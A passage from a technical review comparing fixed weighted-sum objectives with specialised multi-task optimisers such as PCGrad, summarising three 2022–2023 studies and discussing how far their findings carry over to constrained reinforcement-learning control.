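The strongest evidence in favour of weighted sums comes from *multi-task learning*, which trains one neural network to do several jobs. Researchers have proposed many specialised optimisers for it, on the theory that adding the tasks' errors together makes the tasks interfere with each other. One of these optimisers, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, much as RAPCPO does for arrival and cost.

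Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several such optimisers with the plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1. After regularising and tuning the plain sum properly, they found that no optimiser consistently beat it on three image datasets. They also found no significant advantage over it in reinforcement-learning tests with simulated robot arms, using sets of 10 and 50 tasks. With 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and over a week with PCGrad. The advantage that earlier work had reported for PCGrad disappeared after they enlarged the store of past experience, regularised the policy and changed how they normalised rewards.

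In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, sweeping the share of French training examples from 10 to 90 per cent. For French and Chinese, every specialised optimiser produced models on the same trade-off front as the sweep. Most hardly changed their task weights during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, only the sweep produced the best models on new text, at sampling rates near 30 and 70 per cent.

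Xin and colleagues also measured how much a coarse search for the learning rate distorts such comparisons. They simulated searches that each tried three learning rates a factor of ten apart, with a different starting value for each search. The best result varied six to seven times as much between these searches as between random seeds. A new method can therefore appear to win because its learning-rate grid happened to suit it, and running more seeds will not reveal the problem.

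Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show that weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front in linear networks with too few hidden units to fit all the tasks. With a single hidden unit, weighted sums can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two negatively correlated. Otherwise, under mild assumptions, they miss some points. Two tasks always meet this condition, because flipping one sign is enough. Three tasks don't meet it when the product of their three pairwise correlations is negative, because each flip reverses the sign of two correlations and so leaves the product unchanged.

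A small example based on their formulas has three tasks of equal size, with a correlation of $-0.2$ between each pair. One network captures 36 per cent of each task, and no other network does at least as well on all three and better on one. With equal weights it scores $3 \times 0.36 = 1.08$, while a network that captures 60 per cent of two tasks and none of the third scores 1.2. There are three networks of the second kind, one for each omitted task, and choosing among them at random captures 40 per cent of every task on average. This is more than the first network's 36 per cent, so no choice of weights can make the first network optimal.

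Hu and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained networks with one hidden unit to predict three torques of a robot arm from its motion, using 100,000 random weightings. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the front and left much of the centre empty, although two specialised optimisers found balanced solutions in that region. In theory, randomising between networks fills the gap, as mixture policies do in reinforcement learning, but this helps only a user who cares about average error.

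### How far these results carry over to control

Xin and colleagues' warning about coarse grids applies directly to reinforcement learning. Their main finding and that of Kurin and colleagues are harder to apply there, for three reasons.

Multi-task optimisers search for a good compromise between tasks and don't enforce limits. A sweep that matches them can therefore reach good compromises, but it may still need too many runs to hit a required level of safety.

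The conflict also has a different source. Translation into French and translation into Chinese compete only for network capacity, and Hu and colleagues note that a large enough network can reach its best performance on every task at once. The robot-arm tasks of Kurin and colleagues are similar, because each task has its own episodes. A larger network cannot remove the pendulum's trade-off between arriving and saving energy, because the motor still uses energy.

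Finally, a supervised learner trains on the same data whatever the weights are, whereas a controller collects its own data as it trains. If a high energy penalty trains the pendulum to keep still early on, it may never reach the top and receive the reward for getting there. The weight therefore affects which states the controller visits during training, as well as which behaviour earns the most reward. This gives adaptive methods an advantage that the supervised comparisons cannot measure.

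The failures that Hu and colleagues describe may carry over even less. If the dynamics are fixed and a policy can randomise its actions freely, the attainable set is convex, so the gap they describe requires a restricted policy class. In their setting, it also requires at least three tasks, while the plot of cost against reach rate has two scores.

### Missed, costlier or tied

| Outcome for fixed weights | Comparison | Settings tried | Likely reason |
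|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Navigation, three requirements (Roy and colleagues) | 343 | Wide spacing or short training |
| Missed | Robot groups (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Few weights, imperfect training |
| Missed | Chatbot (Dai and colleagues) | 7 | Wide spacing, training path or a different judge |
| Missed | Classifier with a 70 per cent target (Ramirez and colleagues) | 20 | Wide spacing |
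| Missed | Three torques, one hidden unit (Hu and colleagues) | 100,000 | A dent in the front |
| Found at greater expense | Navigation, two requirements (Roy and colleagues) | 49 | Few suitable combinations |
| Found at greater expense | Classifier with half its connections (Ramirez and colleagues) | 7 | Narrow range of suitable weights |
| Tied | Quadruped, against CRPO (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong) | Grid search | Well-tuned penalty |
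| Tied | Translation (Xin and colleagues) | Sweep from 10 to 90 per cent | Optimisers close to fixed weights |
| Tied | Robot arms, 10 and 50 tasks (Kurin and colleagues) | 1 | Well-tuned baseline |

The quadruped belongs under "missed" as well when the comparison is with ROGER, whose weights change with the robot's tilt.

Only Hu and colleagues' result clearly comes from the shape of the Pareto front, and it concerns supervised learning with a deliberately small network. In the other cases, there may be a suitable fixed weight that the sweep skipped or training failed to exploit. Where the constrained method ends with a steady multiplier, one more run with the weight fixed at that value could often distinguish between these explanations. If the run reproduces the constrained result, the sweep was too coarse. If it doesn't, the advantage comes from how the weight changed during training,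 or from a tie that a fixed weight cannot break.
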